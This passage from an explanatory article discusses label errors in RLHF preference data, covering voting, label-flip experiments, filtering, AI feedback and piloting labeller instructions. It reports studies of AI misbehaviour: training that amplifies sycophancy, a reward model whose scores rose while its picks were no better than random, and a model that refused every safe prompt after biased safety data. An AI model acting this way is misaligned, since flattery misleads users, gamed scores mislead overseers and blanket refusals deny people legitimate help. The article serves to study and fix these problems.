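Using voting and the new instructions together works best. In the first two rows, voting alone removes more errors than the new instructions alone, but it triples the cost of every pair, whereas the developer pays for the instructions only once.

The last row assumes that everyone who misreads the rule picks the wrong answer and everyone else picks the right one. Taking a majority vote would then increase the error rate, to 98 per cent with nine labels per pair. If the developer rewrites the rule so that only 20 per cent of raters misread it, a majority of three is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

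Real labels can be this bad. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's judgements of a simulated robot task contradicted the task's true reward 60 per cent of the time in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. Taking the majority of three independent labels would raise the 60 per cent error rate to 65 per cent. The people may have been judging something other than what the reward measured, as labellers do when they misread an instruction.

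Shared errors can also grow during training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if a reward model, on average, scores agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it, even light training on that reward makes agreement more common. They trace the gap in scores to labellers who favour agreeable answers.

Their formula applies to the rule about length. Suppose a language model leaves out useful warnings 30 per cent of the time, and labellers' shared misreading gives those shorter answers one extra point of reward. Training multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(β × 1), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The share of answers without the warning rises to 54 per cent with β at 1, and to 76 per cent with β at 2. Raising β can partly offset random errors, which shrink the gaps between rewards, but it makes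 a shared error worse.

Of these options, only piloting can remove a misreading that most labellers share. But some shared errors have nothing to do with wording. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction. If this is true, clearer instructions wouldn't correct the shift.

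Clearer wording may do little for weakly held preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare answers and then explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They did not object in 91 per cent of these cases, though some may have noticed and kept quiet.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

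Researchers usually study label noise by deliberately reversing some labels and training a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for summaries and dialogue, treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before preference training. Below 30 per cent errors, each additional 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the drop was 20 to 30 points, but training still helped at 45 per cent. On these figures, cutting errors from 16 to 11 per cent would raise the win rate by less than five points.

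*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that reward models' accuracy held up until 30 to 40 per cent of labels were wrong. Its results are more mixed than that. Models trained with 30 per cent of labels reversed kept 79 to 95 per cent of their full accuracy, depending on the dataset and the model. Their predicted probabilities also moved towards 50 per cent as errors increased, as the formula for random errors implies.

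Accuracy isn't very sensitive to label errors because it counts only which answer scores higher. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a public dataset from Anthropic, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed for a small reward model, and 33 per cent for a larger one. The formula for random errors predicts halving at 19 per cent for pairs with a true preference rate of 90 per cent, and at no more than 25 per cent for any pair. The smaller model's result was fairly close to the prediction, but the larger model's gap halved at a higher error rate than the formula allows, perhaps because real reward models don't fit the observed rates exactly.

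Two of Wu's other findings matter more for the invented draft. First, as errors increased to 30 per cent, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Careless labels of any kind may therefore strengthen the preference for long answers that the length rule is supposed to control. Second, reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Labellers also have to rely most on the instructions when pairs are close.

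Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working. One weakness is that Wu treated the original labels as error-free, although the 50 participants agreed with them only 56 per cent of the time.

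Other recent experiments found less harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average benchmark score from 0.843 to 0.757. A random label is right about half the time, so only around a quarter of the labels were wrong. Systematic shifts in the ratings did even less harm, with average scores between 0.808 and 0.846, but a shift along a rating scale doesn't necessarily change which answer is rated higher.

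*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons for training, 33.6 per cent of which were mislabelled. Performance followed the same trend as with clean labels, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons would average out the noise. This supports buying more labels when the errors are random.

Training on problems with checkable answers seems less tolerant of label errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong answers in mathematics training, and accuracy fell measurably even when only 20 to 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. That method rewards a model directly for matching the answer key, so it has no reward model that could average out mistakes across many pairs.

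All of these experiments used artificial errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* is closer to practice because it started with existing preference data from more than 40 public sources. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, but adding checked pairs kept improving it. With about 290,000 checked pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. The checks removed bad pairs as well as wrong labels, so the gain can't be credited to label accuracy alone. Labellers for different sources also followed different instructions, and some of their labels may have looked wrong only for that reason.

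### Noise-tolerant training, filtering and AI feedback

A developer can also adjust the training to allow for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation, the method that skips the separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

When e is 0.16, the correction gives the label as given a weight of 1.24 and the reversed label a weight of −0.24. These weights cancel the average effect of random reversals. The correction fails when e is 0.5, because the divisor is then zero. The developer also has to know e, and a pilot is one way to estimate it.

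This version assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If 80 per cent of labellers misread a rule that affects 2 per cent of pairs, the rule adds only 1.6 points to the overall error rate, and the correction barely changes the labels on those pairs, most of which are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate chance of reversal for each pair, and this held up better than uniform corrections as errors increased. However, the researchers created the reversals themselves. The data also give a training method little evidence of a misreading that most labellers share.

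The type of reward model also matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that the standard Bradley-Terry design beat simpler classifiers only when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the Bradley-Terry design got steadily worse with 10 to 20 per cent of labels wrong, while the paper's own design improved slightly.

Filtering means finding suspicious pairs after collection and removing them or reversing their labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods on four datasets. The best method removed a pair when most of a panel of six reward models disagreed with its label. This raised the trained model's average score from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's data and from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2. Removing the pairs whose labels a single AI judge disagreed with lowered the HelpSteer2 score to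 5.66. Many of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the panel rejected had poor prompts, such as greetings and vague questions.

Researchers disagree about what to do with suspicious pairs. Yeh and Li got better results from removing them than from reversing their labels. But *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports an improvement from reversing the weakest 20 per cent of labels, and *RLTHF* (2025) from reversing the 20 to 25 per cent that a model disputed. The results may differ because the pairs were suspicious for different reasons. Reversing a label helps if the rater pressed the wrong button, but not if both answers are bad.

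When a developer has unusual rules on refusals, filtering may discard labels that follow them correctly, because a panel of public reward models does not account for those rules. Yeh and Li also scored the results with another reward model, which may favor the same responses as the panel.

AI feedback has the same problem unless somebody tells the model the rules. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points in the first round, compared with 2.3 points for filtering by people. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already checked added 0.9 points. Newer models may do better. AI labellers also have a clear advantage over human labellers when a developer rewords an unclear rule, because they can apply the new wording to the whole dataset within hours.

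### The cost of vague instructions at OpenAI

That advantage was one reason why OpenAI researchers moved some safety judgements from people to a language model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which labellers ranked answers to people who had mentioned self-harm. The instructions didn't cover every detail, and some labellers favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. The researchers note that fixing such a problem often means relabelling or collecting new data.

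The second problem was harder to see. Labellers produced four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for varied answers but did not say how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal, which labellers would then rate low. Only a third of the safe prompts had a low-rated refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. After training, the model got a perfect safety score but also refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training data, and the labellers had been doing similar work for months.

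The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The resulting model still refused about 15 per cent of safe prompts in a human evaluation. As an alternative, they split the policy into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology", and had a language model judge each one. They used 518 hand-labelled answers to refine the wording of those judgements. The model trained this way refused 3 per cent of safe prompts, but it produced slightly more unsafe answers (about 3 per cent, against none).

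A pilot might well have caught the hotline problem if it had included self-harm prompts from several countries and asked labellers for their reasons. Measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the second problem, because the labellers had not misread anything. The developer would have found it by counting how often refusals appeared among the low-rated answers. A pilot should therefore check whether the data contain good and bad examples of each behaviour that the rules cover.

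Mu and colleagues caution that their method suits rules that are easy to judge and would be harder to apply to essay quality. The language model's instructions also needed several rounds of testing and rewriting, so a pilot is still necessary with AI feedback.

### When to stop piloting

A developer should end piloting when new wording no longer settles disagreements, or when another round would cost more than the errors it would remove.

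For the first test, the developer can sort the disagreements again after each revision. If the new rules settled 14 of the 54 disagreements in the invented pilot, 40 would remain, and 17 of those would still be about length or refusals, which is enough to justify another revision. That revision might leave only five, with both labellers in each case explaining the rule correctly but differing over whether a particular harm is "serious". More wording would then lengthen the instructions but do little to settle the disagreements.

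The second test depends on the size of the contract. Another pilot and split-sample test would cost about $12,000 in labelling, plus staff time. On a $500,000 contract, raising agreement from 80 to 81 per cent saves about $17,000 in labelling, so a one-point gain could pay for the round. But the developer would need roughly 25,000 pairs per version to confirm such a small gain. On large contracts, the developer will probably run out of useful wording changes before further rounds stop paying for themselves. On a $20,000 contract, agreement would have to reach 98 per cent to justify the same round, so it makes more sense to stop after a desk review, a few interviews and one small pilot.

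These calculations include only random errors. If the labels keep differing from the developer's reference labels in the same direction, another pilot round is worthwhile no matter how high the agreement is.

### Changing the rules after launch

Rules will change during collection, because users make new kinds of requests and developers revise their policies. Labellers can also drift away from rules that haven't changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this. A developer can combine the two by mixing a few pairs with known reference labels into each week's work. If accuracy on those pairs falls while the rules stay the same, the labellers probably need a reminder rather than a new rule. Weekly reviews of a sample of labels, which Mu and colleagues describe, are better than these pairs at finding gaps in the instructions.

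A new rule needs its own small pretest, with a few interviews and a test on about 100 affected pairs per version. The developer should then switch all labellers on the same day and give the instructions a new version number. It helps to release minor changes in batches.

When a rule changes, the developer can keep the old labels it doesn't affect. If a new rule affects 2 per cent of 50,000 pairs, relabelling those 1,000 pairs at five minutes each costs about $4,200, compared with $208,000 for the whole set. A language model can search for the affected pairs, and a person can check a sample of the pairs it didn't flag. If relabelling is too expensive, the developer should remove the affected pairs, because their old labels would counteract the new ones. If 1,000 old labels favour refusing to help with the garden shed and similar requests, and 1,000 new ones favour helping, the reward model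 fits them best by giving both answers the same score.
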